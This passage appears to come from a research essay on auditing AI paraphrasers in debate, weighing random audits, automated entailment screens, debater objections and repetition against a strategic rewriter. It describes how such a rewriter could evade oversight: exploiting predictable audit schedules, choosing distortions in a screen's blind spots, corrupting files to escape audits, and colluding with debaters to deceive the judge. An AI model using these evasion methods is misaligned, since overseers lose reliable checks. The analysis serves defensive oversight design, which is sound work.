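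That's a big improvement for no extra work. The organisation would need more than 18 audits before it was worth auditing any ordinary rewrites, since 18 are just enough to reduce the expected loss on the high-stake ones to 1. If reviewers noticed only half of the distortions, the best use of ten audits would be the same, but the worst expected loss would be 7.5.

The calculation assumes that any reviewer can check any rewrite. Blocki and colleagues allow for auditors who can check only some targets, perhaps because they lack the expertise for the others. Suppose that ten of the 20 high-stake rewrites are about medicine, and that the only reviewer who understands them has time for two audits. Their audit probability can't exceed 20%, so the expected loss from distorting one of them rises from 5 to 8, and a strategic rewriter would concentrate on medicine. Hiring another medical reviewer would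 then help more than hiring several generalists.

Reviewer sensitivity may also vary between rewrites. Replacing $s$ with a per-rewrite $s_i$ gives more audits, at equal stakes, to rewrites where reviewers miss more distortions. Technical arguments with long chains of conditions might therefore deserve extra audits, even if their claims are no more important than others.

### A pivotal claim labelled ordinary

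The best allocation depends on knowing the stakes. A person or an AI model has to label the stakes of each rewrite before the audits begin, and some labels will be wrong. If a pivotal claim is labelled ordinary, reviewers never look at it, so the rewriter can distort it with no risk. The loss is then the full 10, worse than the 9.5 under uniform audits.

The obvious remedy is a random floor, a minimum audit probability for every rewrite regardless of its label. Suppose the organisation draws two of its ten audits from all 200 rewrites and the other eight from the high-stake rewrites not already selected. Every rewrite then has at least a 1% chance of an audit, which is so low that the mislabelled claim still causes an average loss of 9.9.

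| Allocation of ten audits | Audit chance for a high-stake rewrite | Audit chance for an ordinary rewrite | Worst expected loss if all labels are right | Expected loss from a mislabelled pivotal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| By stakes | 50% | 0% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| By stakes, with a random floor | 41% | 1% | 5.9 | 9.9 |

Suppose that each of the 20 pivotal claims has an independent chance of being mislabeled, and that the rewriter can tell which labels are wrong. If the chance is 5%, at least one label is wrong in 64% of periods. The average loss under allocation by stakes is then $0.64\times 10 + 0.36\times 5$, or about 8.2, which is still better than uniform sampling. If the chance is about 11%, at least one label is wrong in 90% of periods and the average loss rises to 9.5. Against such a rewriter, labels that miss one pivotal claim in nine are no better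 than no labels.

The random floor doesn't change this break-even point. It moves the allocation part of the way towards uniform sampling, which helps when the labels are bad and weakens the audit somewhat when they are good. A better reason for the floor is that it can reveal whether the labels are bad. Reviewers who look only at rewrites labelled high-stakes will never see a pivotal claim labelled ordinary.

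Even so, an organisation with a floor of two audits per period would learn slowly. Over 50 periods, about 90 of the 100 floor audits would fall on rewrites labelled ordinary. If reviewers found no pivotal claims in any of them, the upper limit on mislabelling, by the rule of three, would be about 3.3% of rewrites labelled ordinary. There could still be six mislabelled claims in each period. An organisation that relies heavily on labels should probably have people check a sample of them directly, which takes less time than fully comparing two texts.

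Neither the rewriter nor another copy of the same model should assign the labels. Whoever does should work from the originals, because a rewrite that plays down a pivotal claim will make it look ordinary. This works well against a rewriter acting alone, but less well when a debater is cooperating with the rewriter, because the debater wrote the originals.

Some pivotal claims will look ordinary even to a careful, independent labeller. For example, the two facts about the hospital's old machines matter only together, so a labeller who reads the two arguments separately may rate both as low-stakes. Labellers have to consider the whole debate, which is slower and harder to do consistently.

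Looking briefly for clues before allocating the audits might also help. In Liu and Shen's simulated games, auditors who did this got better results than those who went straight to full audits, even when the extra budget was small. The gain was large when clues used little of the budget and were reasonably accurate. Those games had randomly generated payoffs, so they don't show how reliable the clues would be in debate.

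### Many small distortions

So far the rewriter has been limited to one distortion. The ordinary rewrites went unaudited because a loss of 1 was smaller than an expected loss of 5. But a rewriter could distort all 180 ordinary rewrites. If the losses added up, the total would be 180, and without a random floor no reviewer would see any of the distorted texts.

Whether the losses add up depends on where the distortions are. Ten slightly softened claims may not change any verdicts if they are spread across ten debates, but they might well do so if they all disadvantage the same side of one debate. Several shifts of the size Wu and colleagues measured could together decide a close debate, although nobody appears to have measured how they combine.

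The random floor is much more useful when the rewriter distorts many rewrites. If it distorts 60 of the 200 rewrites, two floor audits have a 51% chance of including at least one of them. If it distorts all 180 ordinary rewrites, the chance is 99%. Small distortions are easy to overlook. If reviewers notice only half of them and the rewriter distorts 60 rewrites in each period, two floor audits per period have a 28% chance of catching at least one in any single period and about an 80% chance over five periods.

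This is another reason for reviewers to record distortions that look harmless. A pattern of trivial changes that always favour one side would be good evidence that the rewriter is strategic, or at least badly biased.

How much of the review budget should go to the floor depends on what the organisation does after finding a distortion. If reviewers only correct the distortions they find, auditing a high-stake rewrite is worth ten times as much as auditing an ordinary one, and the floor is a poor use of the budget. If one finding leads the organisation to stop using the rewriter and recheck its earlier work, even a small chance of exposing widespread tampering may justify the floor.

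### Pollution on unwatched days

Auditing every twentieth rewrite also gives a 5% sampling rate and is simpler to organise than a random draw. But a rewriter that worked out the pattern could keep every twentieth rewrite faithful and distort the 19 in between without risk.

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides real-world evidence about predictable schedules. Measuring airborne particles has traditionally taken a lot of manual work, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites operate only one day in six and publishes each year's dates in advance. It preferred a regular cycle partly because random dates would have cost more to administer.

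Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and was undetectable when that level had been far below the limit. Polluters and local governments seem to have responded to the schedule mainly when a bad reading would have had serious consequences.

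The schedule itself is the most likely cause. Zou identified 490 closures of sites on the six-day cycle. The gap of about 2.1% around these sites disappeared after they closed, even though the same calendar still applied elsewhere. He found no gap around sites that monitored every day. He also found none for hazardous pollutants that sites measured on the six-day cycle but that had no legal limit.

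Local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. When cities expect bad air, they sometimes issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that a city was about 10% more likely to begin such a warning on a monitored day. This probably affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, so it can't explain the whole gap.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 2014 to 2020, found a different pattern from Zou's. Pollution was about 9% higher when sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, but the analysis of sites on a one-day-in-six schedule was inconclusive. Zou had found a clear gap at the six-day sites and no significant one at the three-day sites. The Inspector General's staff also found about 4% more pollution when daily sites were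 off, which a published schedule can't explain because those sites are supposed to run every day. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

Zou's study is the stronger evidence about schedules because the closures let him compare the same places with and without an incentive to exploit the calendar. The investigators still thought the risk was serious enough to recommend that the EPA restrict access to the calendar, and the EPA agreed.

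The result for daily sites suggests a different danger, that the inspected party may influence when inspections happen. State and local agencies run the monitors and face penalties if the readings are too high. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* for whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, an earlier EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were off more often on high-pollution days than on other days. Some of these shutdowns may have innocent causes, such as equipment that fails in smoke.

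The equivalent in a debate audit would be a selected rewrite that a reviewer can't check because the original is missing or the file won't open. The organisation should count the audit as a failure until somebody finds out what happened, rather than quietly draw a replacement. Otherwise, a rewriter with access to the files could avoid audits by deleting or corrupting them.

Live information about monitoring can be as useful for evading it as a schedule. In 2017, Texas gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor recorded less pollution. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants the same kind of access and withdrew it after a similar allegation. A debate rewriter should likewise have no access to the audit queue, the reviewers' notes or any other sign of what the reviewers are checking.

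### Fix the rewrites, then roll the dice

Every rewrite must be final before the draw that might select it. Otherwise, even if the draw is unpredictable, the rewriter could wait for the result, make the selected rewrites faithful and distort the others. The labels must also be final before the draw, because changing a label changes the audit probability.

Many American states check election results with a risk-limiting audit, in which people examine a random sample of paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Before sampling starts, officials prepare a ballot manifest, a list of every batch of ballots and the number of ballots in it. Without a complete list, they couldn't give every ballot the right chance of selection, and somebody could leave out a batch they didn't want checked.

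Washington State collects election results before it selects ballots to audit. One version of *WAC 434-261-116*, in the Washington Administrative Code, requires counties to submit their manifests and unofficial results by the sixth day after the election. On the seventh day, officials hold a public meeting and take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number with at least 20 digits, which becomes the seed for a program that selects the ballots. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can rerun the program to confirm the selection, but nobody could have predicted it before the dice were rolled. Colorado began its 2025 audit by rolling 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting for the same purpose, as the Colorado Department of State announced in *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*.

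Officials also need to know that nobody has altered the files since the draw. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require counties that practise the audit to hash and upload their manifest and vote records. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character changes the code, so officials can detect a later alteration by computing the hash again.

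For a debate audit, the order would be:

1. The organisation stores the originals where neither the debaters nor the rewriter can alter them.
2. The rewriter finishes the whole batch, and the organisation stores the rewrites and their labels and publishes a hash of everything.
3. People roll dice in front of witnesses, and a program uses the result to select rewrites according to their audit probabilities.
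4. Reviewers compare the selected rewrites with the stored originals.

The originals need as much protection as the rewrites. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that the paper ballots are intact, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". A debate audit has the same weakness if the rewriter can edit the originals to match its distortions.

Waiting for a whole period's rewrites would delay the early debates. The organisation could instead make a separate draw for each rewrite as soon as it is final, with a 5% chance of an audit. For 2,000 rewrites, this gives 100 audits on average and usually between about 80 and 120, so the reviewers' workload would be less predictable. But there is no fixed quota that might run out, and the last rewrite of the period has the same chance of an audit as the first.

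### More audits when the verdict is close

Risk-limiting audits also examine more ballots when the margin of victory is small. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop without a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a 10% limit, a wrong outcome should lead to a full count at least 90% of the time, whether software error or fraud caused it.

Lindeman and Stark give an example in which the reported winner has 60% of the vote. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 1.18 for each ballot that supports the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot that supports anyone else. If the score rises above 9.9, they stop because the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough. If it falls below 0.011, they count everything by hand. When the winner really has 60%, they can expect to examine about 120 ballots. The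 figure rises to 480 for a winner with 55% and to 3,860 for one with 52%.

Another version is closer to an audit of rewrites because it compares the voting system's reading of each selected ballot with a person's. If the auditors find no discrepancies, they can stop after 48 ballots when the margin is 10% of the ballots cast, 96 when it is 5%, and 240 when it is 2%. At the 5% margin, each ballot for a loser that the system counted for the winner adds another 140 ballots to the sample. If the evidence is too weak after the first sample, Colorado's officials draw more ballots at random, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*.

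Reviewers must check a much larger share of the rewrites in a debate than of the ballots in an election. An election result depends on thousands or millions of ballots, and each wrong reading changes a margin by only one or two votes. A debate has perhaps ten rewrites, and one distortion may reverse the verdict. The table shows how many of the ten rewrites reviewers must check to have at most a 10% chance of missing every distortion, assuming that they notice any distortion in the rewrites they check and that each distortion is in a different rewrite.

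| Distortions needed to change the verdict | Rewrites to check out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |

Closer verdicts need more checking, as close elections do, because fewer distortions can change them. But even a verdict that four distortions could reverse requires four audits, so a budget of 100 audits would cover only 25 of the 200 debates at that rate.

It is also hard to know which row applies. The judge's confidence is an unreliable substitute for an election's margin of victory, because the judge formed it by reading the rewrites. Faking a large margin in an election takes many false votes, which makes the fraud easier for a random sample to find, whereas a single serious distortion in a debate could leave the judge very confident in the wrong answer. If the organisation audited confident verdicts less, a strategic rewriter would have a reason to prefer distortions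 that make the judge confident. The organisation can reasonably add audits when a verdict is close, but it shouldn't take them from the random floor, which has to cover lopsided verdicts too.

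## What can automated checks, objections and repetition add to random checks?

People can audit only 5% of the 2,000 rewrites, but a program can compare every one with its original. Debaters can make the same comparison within their own debate, and each has a reason to object to changes that hurt its case. An organisation can also have debaters repeat their pivotal claims, so that a rewriter would have to distort a claim several times to suppress it. A strategic rewriter could learn to exploit the weak spots that all of these methods have.

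### Checking the meaning in both directions

An automated screen needs a test of whether two texts mean the same thing. The usual test is entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two texts mean the same if each entails the other. The screen therefore asks whether the original supports everything in the rewrite, and whether the rewrite preserves everything in the original. These are the answers for the hospital examples:

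| Distortion | Does the original support the rewrite? | Does the rewrite preserve the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened claim | No | Yes |
| Dropped condition | No | Yes |
| Softened claim | Yes | No |
| Omitted premise | Yes | No |
| Reversed relation | No | No |
| Changed attribution | No | No |

A screen that asked only one of the questions would miss two of the six. The dropped condition is the least obvious. "The update is safe" is shorter than "The update is safe if remote access is off" but claims more, so the original doesn't support it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same point about translating mathematical statements into formal code, where a check in only one direction passes versions that claim too much or too little, depending on the direction.

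Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, used both directions in a system that rewrites claims from conversations before fact-checking them. A model estimates the probability of entailment each way, and the system takes the lower of the two. An average can hide a failure in one direction, since scores of 0.95 and 0.10 average 0.53. The final score also includes a penalty for contradictions and gives a little weight to embedding similarity. If the score is too low, the system discards the rewrite and uses the original.

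That last step would be a mistake in debate, because a debater could get its own persuasive prose in front of the judge by writing arguments that no rewriter can paraphrase cleanly. Asking a different model for a new rewrite would be better.

How to combine the two answers also depends on the purpose of the check. *BALAR* (2026) tests entailment in both directions when marking answers to puzzles, but accepts an answer if entailment holds in just one direction, because such an answer is often correct and only leaves out minor details. For a debate, the same rule would accept a rewrite that omits a premise.

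Even the strict version misses changes of emphasis. A rewrite that swaps the two halves of "The update is slow, but it is safe" passes in both directions, so a person has to decide whether the new order matters.

### AI checkers miss omissions

AI models answer the first question much better than the second. The best evidence is a benchmark of 500 pairs of medical notes that Fox and colleagues released in August 2026. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one planted error, which is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. An AI judge reads the consultation transcript and scores each note. The result is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

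Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, varying what it checked, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The version that did best on omissions was almost useless when it assessed one note at a time, as a screen does. It flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

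These judges had to answer without reasoning first. With a large reasoning budget, one of them improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions in a smaller set of pairs, but judges given more reasoning also got better at spotting added and altered content, so the gap didn't close. The gap also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), AI reviewers tried to correct answer keys containing planted mistakes. They removed 71% to 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones.

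Unlike these checkers, a debate screen would have two versions of the same text to compare. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best average F1 score, which penalises both missed lines and wrongly reported ones, was 71.2%. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into poems instead, all three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%. They suspect that models' attention mechanism has trouble with gaps because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average.

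Those scores are out of date for simple texts. A reproduction in *Croissant Tasks* (2026) scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 23% to 45% on changes to computer code, depending on the instructions. Even an ordinary file-comparison program would find all the missing lines, but it wouldn't help with a debate rewrite, where nearly every sentence has changed. The medical benchmark is therefore probably a better guide, although paraphrases should be easier to check than notes made from a conversation.

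Rare distortions may also be harder for automated checks to catch. Fu and colleagues found that models were worse at identifying missing lines when fewer were missing. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), which includes a similar test with whole sentences, describes scattered single deletions as hard to detect and large gaps as easy, so a rewriter trying to avoid detection would delete a single sentence.

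### Turning one question into forty

"Is anything missing?" is hard to answer because the checker has nothing to look up. With a list of the original's facts, the checker can instead answer a series of easy questions, such as "Does the note record the allergy?" Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

The first method is a pipeline in which one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so the note can't influence the list. A second stage removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, leaving about 38. The pipeline then looks for each fact in the note and flags the note if any critical one is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. The second method uses a single prompt to have a model list the facts and check them itself, and the model can reason at length. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with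 an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones, at about a tenth of the pipeline's cost per note.

For omissions of critical facts, the detection rates were 39.7% and 58.9%. Both methods still miss a great deal.

Asking a judge for a separate answer on each fact seems to matter more than giving it the list of facts. In one comparison, giving a judge the list but asking for one overall score raised the result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, while asking for separate answers raised it to 0.79. Averaging those answers lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes an average. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%. People seem to make the same mistake when they give a summary one overall label.

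The pipeline's overall score was poor at picking out added or altered statements (0.66), since an invented claim doesn't remove any fact from the fact list. A debate screen therefore needs to check separately that each of the original's claims appears in the rewrite and that each of the rewrite's claims has support in the original.

### False flags use up the budget

Even low false-alarm rates would produce many false flags across 2,000 rewrites. For example, if nearly all the rewrites were faithful and a debate screen performed like the medical ones, a rate of 2.7% would produce about 54 false flags and a rate of 6.2% about 124, while the organisation can audit only 100 rewrites.

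False alarms could be much more common on real texts. When Fox and colleagues ran the two methods on notes from commercial AI scribes, the false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%, which would mean 448 and 884 flags. Some of those flags were probably right, because the notes had passed an earlier review but weren't known to be complete. Even so, an organisation has to set its own threshold on real rewrites that people have checked, rather than copy one from a benchmark. When Fox and colleagues set the single prompt's threshold this way, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

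### When the distortion is in the blind spot

Suppose that a good screen catches a fraction $c$ of accidental distortions, and that people have enough time to check all its flags as well as their random sample. If reviewers always confirm a distortion that the screen has found, the chance of catching any one distortion is

$$P = c + (1-c)fs,$$

where $f$ is the sampling rate and $s$ is reviewer sensitivity. With $c = 80\%$, $f = 5\%$ and $s = 0.7$, this is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.035$, or about 81%. Without the screen it is 3.5%. If reviewers recognised only 70% of the distortions that the screen pointed out, the figure would be about 57%, which is still a huge improvement.

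The formula treats every distortion as equally likely to escape the screen. A strategic rewriter would choose a kind that the screen never catches. The first term then disappears, and the chance of detection falls back to 3.5%. This can happen even if the rewriter has no access to the screen's code. If training penalizes the rewriter whenever the screen raises a flag, the distortions that survive will be the ones the screen misses.

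An organisation can also create this problem by accident if it lets the rewriter retry after every flag until its text passes, because this selects for distortions that the screen can't detect. It should keep a record of every flagged attempt and have a person check some of the rewrites that passed on a later attempt.

### Letting the screen's confidence decide

A screen can also give each rewrite a confidence score, and people can then check those with low scores. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, developed rules for doing this with a guarantee about the share of errors that escape human review. Their simplest rule audits every decision that scores below a threshold $\tau$ and spot-checks each of the others with a small probability $\gamma$.

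The threshold moves whenever an audit finds an error. If the decision had a probability $\pi$ of being audited, and the organisation is willing to let a share $\alpha$ of the errors escape, then

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + \eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Take $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 5\%$. An error below the threshold has $\pi = 1$, so finding it lowers the threshold slightly, by $0.1\eta$. An error found by a spot check has $\pi = 0.05$ and raises the threshold by $17\eta$, which means many more audits. The difference is so large because spot checks cover only one in 20 of the high-scoring decisions. Each error they find probably represents about 19 others that nobody checked.

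The guarantee needs no assumption about the confidence scores, which can even be meaningless. It says that the share of errors escaping review differs from $\alpha$ by no more than

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n},$$

where $n$ is the expected number of errors. Good scores are needed only to save work.

The bound is weak for rare errors. With $\gamma = 5\%$, the second term alone is $20/n$. That is 5 percentage points for 400 distortions but 250 for the eight pivotal ones, and a bound above 100 guarantees nothing. Applying the rule to all 400 instead would exceed the budget of 100 audits, because letting no more than 10% of them escape means auditing at least 360 distorted rewrites, even if the scores are perfect. Gibbs and colleagues' rules also let the number of audits rise and fall as necessary, so they don't fit a fixed budget.

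They also assume that auditors are always right. If auditors notice only 70% of the distortions in the rewrites they check, they still miss about 37% of all distortions when they audit 90% of the distorted rewrites.

The savings can vanish if someone tries to defeat the rule. Gibbs and colleagues prove that, when an adversary arranges the data, the largest share of decisions anyone can guarantee to leave unaudited in the long run is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)q$, where $q$ is the share of decisions that score higher than every error. If a strategic rewriter gets the highest possible score for one distortion, $q$ is zero. With $\alpha = 10\%$, people would then have to audit 90% of decisions, which is no better than choosing at random.

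The rules did well in experiments, where errors were common. In the two tests on unsafe AI responses, for example, 30% and 21% of the responses were unsafe. For rare pivotal distortions, the spot check is the most useful part of the method, because only it can reveal that a high-confidence screening result is wrong.

### Letting the debaters object

Unlike an automated screen, the debaters have a stake in the outcome. A debater should object when a distortion weakens their own argument or strengthens their opponent's. Both debaters must be able to see the original and the rewrite of every argument, although the judge still reads only the rewrites.

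Objections help most when the rewriter cooperates with one of the debaters. That debater will keep quiet, but its opponent is about to lose because of the distortion, so it has a strong reason to point to the exact claim that changed. The reviewer then only has to compare a sentence or two.

No published experiment appears to have tested objections to rewrites, so nobody knows how often debaters would notice a distortion or how many of their objections would be honest.

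A debater that gets a second chance at its wording whenever it objects will object often. Two debaters that each object to every rewrite would produce 4,000 objections in a period, and even one objection per debater per debate could mean 400. AI critics can also make mistakes without any incentive to do so. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs in code than unaided people did, but also invented bugs. People working with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone, so it makes sense to have a person rule on objections.

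A small penalty for rejected objections should deter most of the frivolous ones. Suppose that a debater gains $g$ when a reviewer upholds its objection and loses $k$ when the reviewer rejects it. If the chance of success is $q$, objecting is worthwhile only when

$$qg > (1-q)k.$$

Suppose also that reviewers uphold 70% of the objections to real distortions and 5% of the frivolous ones. Debaters then benefit on average from objecting to real distortions if the penalty is less than about 2.3 times the gain, and from frivolous objections if it is less than about 5% of the gain. A penalty between these limits, such as half the gain, would deter frivolous objections while keeping honest ones worthwhile. A penalty of three times the gain would also deter debaters who had found real distortions, because three in ten of their objections would fail.

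The penalty should reduce the debater's training reward without affecting the verdict, since a bad objection doesn't make an argument wrong. The penalty won't settle disputes over ambiguous originals, where both debaters may have a reasonable chance of winning.

### What neither debater reports

If the debaters are AI models, they may have the same trouble with omissions as the screen. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting information. Eleven AI systems reviewed the papers. The best found 71 errors, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Running the same general-purpose model again found no further errors, so most of the benefit came from using different systems.

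The reviewers in that study saw only the altered papers, whereas a debater would have both versions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an extra checker's errors will be independent of the first's. If a screen misses 20% of distortions and the debaters miss 40%, together they miss 8% when their errors are independent, but 20% when the debaters catch none of the distortions that the screen missed.

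Fact lists could help here too. Before the rewrite, each debater could submit a short list of the claims its case depends on, quoting the original for each. Afterwards, the debater would check the rewrite against the list, one claim at a time. The quotations stop a debater from adding claims it never made. The opponent should list the same argument's qualifications and concessions, since the debater who made the argument may not object if the rewrite drops them.

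Objections fail completely if both debaters try to lead the judge to the wrong answer. They may be copies of one model, and training might reward them for deceiving the judge together. They could also informally agree that each will ignore distortions that help the other. The organisation then couldn't tell their silence from satisfaction with the rewrites. Random audits can reveal the problem because they don't depend on objections. If audits find several obvious distortions that the disadvantaged debater never mentioned, the organisation should stop treating silence as evidence that the rewrites are faithful.

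### Repeating the pivotal claim

An important claim is harder to suppress if the debater states it more than once. While building their benchmark, Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they looked for in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still there somewhere or the edited note no longer read naturally.

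Suppose that a debater states a pivotal claim in three separate arguments and the judge will believe it after reading any one of them. The rewriter must now distort three rewrites instead of one. With a sampling rate of 5% and $s = 0.7$, the chance that random audits catch at least one of the distortions rises from 3.5% to

$$1-(1-0.035)^3 \approx 10\%.$$

Repeating the claim three times within one argument helps much less. Reviewers may more easily notice one of three distortions in the same text, but there is still only a 5% chance that anyone will read it.

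Repetition can also cause a screen to miss a deletion. In 57 of the benchmark's notes, the main statement of a fact is missing but a full restatement remains elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its false-alarm rate on complete notes. Both methods check whether the fact appears anywhere in the note, so the restatement is enough for the note to pass.

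If a restatement of the claim survives, it may be enough for the judge, in which case the distortion isn't pivotal, but where the claim appears can matter. Suppose a debater says in its opening that the update is untested on old machines, then says it again to answer the claim that the update is safe everywhere. A rewriter could keep the first statement and drop the second, leaving the opponent's point apparently unanswered. A debate screen should therefore check each statement against the corresponding part of the rewrite. Fox and colleagues suggest a similar section-by-section check for medical notes, but they haven't tested it.

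Repetition makes debates longer too, and some judges favour length. It is best kept for the few claims on a debater's list.

### Asking two models to rewrite

Another form of repetition is to have two models rewrite every argument independently and compare the results. If each distorts a particular claim in the same way with probability $p$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then both make that distortion with probability

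$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 1\%$ and no correlation, this is one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, it is about 31 in 10,000.

Errors in the two rewrites are very likely to be somewhat correlated. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a finding by Richter and Papadakis that models given an underspecified programming task tend to settle on the same wrong interpretation. An ambiguous sentence in a debate could easily have the same effect. "The update did not work on all the machines" might become "The update failed on some machines" in both rewrites, and comparing them would show no disagreement. Using models from different developers should reduce the problem, but those models have often learned from similar text.

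Accidental distortions cause a more practical problem. If one rewrite in five contains a distortion and the errors are independent, at least one of the two versions will be distorted for 36% of the originals. Reviewers would then have up to 720 disagreements to examine, most of them trivial.

The organisation could compare verdicts instead. It would show the judge one complete set of rewrites, show the other set to a fresh copy of the judge, and investigate the debates in which the two verdicts differ. This targets pivotal distortions directly and leaves out most trivial ones. It also reduces the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200. But an inconsistent judge would raise false alarms. If it reached different verdicts on identical material 10% of the time, the organisation would investigate about 20 debates needlessly. With human judges, the first reading of a debate would influence the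 second, so the method would require twice as many judges.

### Dividing a hundred audits

The same reviewers have to handle flags, objections and random checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, where staff have time to double-check only some benefit decisions. Staff could check cases that a statistical model rated as risky, check possible errors flagged by an AI system, or do both. When they did both, they checked all the flags first and then the unflagged cases in order of risk. Under the main assumptions, using risk ratings alone cost about seven times as much as the combination.

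Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. In the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, 80% of its flags are right, and checking a flag takes half as long as checking one category of a case, such as earned income. The AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file shows it.

The same idea can be applied to the 100 debate audits, with the earlier guess that eight of the 2,000 rewrites contain a pivotal distortion and another 392 contain a lesser one. The following assumptions are also needed:

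- The screen performs like Fox and colleagues' pipeline. It flags 40% of the pivotal distortions, 2.7% of the faithful rewrites and 8.5% of the rewrites with a lesser distortion, which is the pipeline's rate for omissions that weren't critical. That makes about 80 flags.
- The debaters make 60 objections. They object to half of the pivotal distortions, independently of the screen.
- Checking one flagged or disputed claim takes a third as long as a full audit. This follows from the earlier example, in which reading an argument took as long as checking three of its nine claims.
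- Reviewers confirm 90% of the real distortions that somebody points out to them, and notice 70% of the others in the rewrites they audit.

Reviewing the flags then takes as long as about 27 audits and reviewing the objections takes as long as 20, leaving time for 53 random checks. The last row of the table is for the single prompt instead of the pipeline. The prompt would produce about 157 flags, which would take as long to review as 52 audits.

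| Audits' worth of time for flags, objections and random checks | Chance of catching an accidental pivotal distortion | Chance of catching one that nobody points out | Upper limit on the rate of pivotal distortions if random audits find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 27, 20, 53 | 64% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 52, 20, 28 | 72% | 1.0% | about 15% |

The middle division looks like the best of the three. Compared with random checks alone, it raises the chance of catching an accidental pivotal distortion by about 60 percentage points, while the already very poor protection against a distortion in the blind spot falls by less than two points. Even if the debaters notice everything the screen detects, the chance of catching an accidental distortion is still about 46%. The noisier screen in the last row adds only eight points and takes nearly half of the remaining random audits.

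The larger drawback of the middle division, shown in the last column, is that with fewer random checks the organisation learns less about how often pivotal distortions occur. It can recover some of this information by pooling results from several periods. Four periods would give 212 random audits, and if reviewers found no pivotal distortions in them, the upper limit would be about 2%, provided the rewriter hadn't changed.

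The organisation should set aside time for the random audits first, including the random floor, and then deal with objections. It can use the remaining time for flags, starting with the most important claims, and put any time left over into more random checks. This reverses the order of priority in the SNAP simulation. If the screen's false-alarm rate jumped to 22.4%, as it did on real medical notes, checking the flags alone would take as long as about 150 audits, and a rule that dealt with flags first would leave no time for random checks. A rewriter or debater could cause this deliberately by adding harmless oddities that set off the screen.

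The random draw should include rewrites that already have a flag or an objection. Otherwise, the sample won't show how often distortions occur, or what share of them the screen and the debaters miss. With 53 random audits, the sampling rate is 2.65%, so each unreported pivotal distortion they find represents, on average, about 38 in the whole batch. One such finding is a good reason to move time from flags to random checks in the next period.

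## What does catching a distortion achieve?

When an audit finds a distortion, the organisation can correct the verdict and use the finding to train the rewriter. The prospect of a penalty may also deter a strategic rewriter from trying again. A hundred audits per period are much more effective for some of these purposes than for others.

### Before or after the verdict

An audit can prevent harm only if it comes before anyone acts on the verdict. Suppose a rewrite drops the condition "if remote access is off", and the judge rules that the hospital's update is safe. If a reviewer notices the omission before the hospital installs the update, the hospital can wait for a new verdict. A week after installation, the organisation can still reopen the debate, but intruders may already be in the network.

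The same is true when verdicts serve as training rewards. Before a training step, the organisation can delete the reward for a corrupted win. Afterwards, the reward has changed the model, and the effect of one example is hard to remove.

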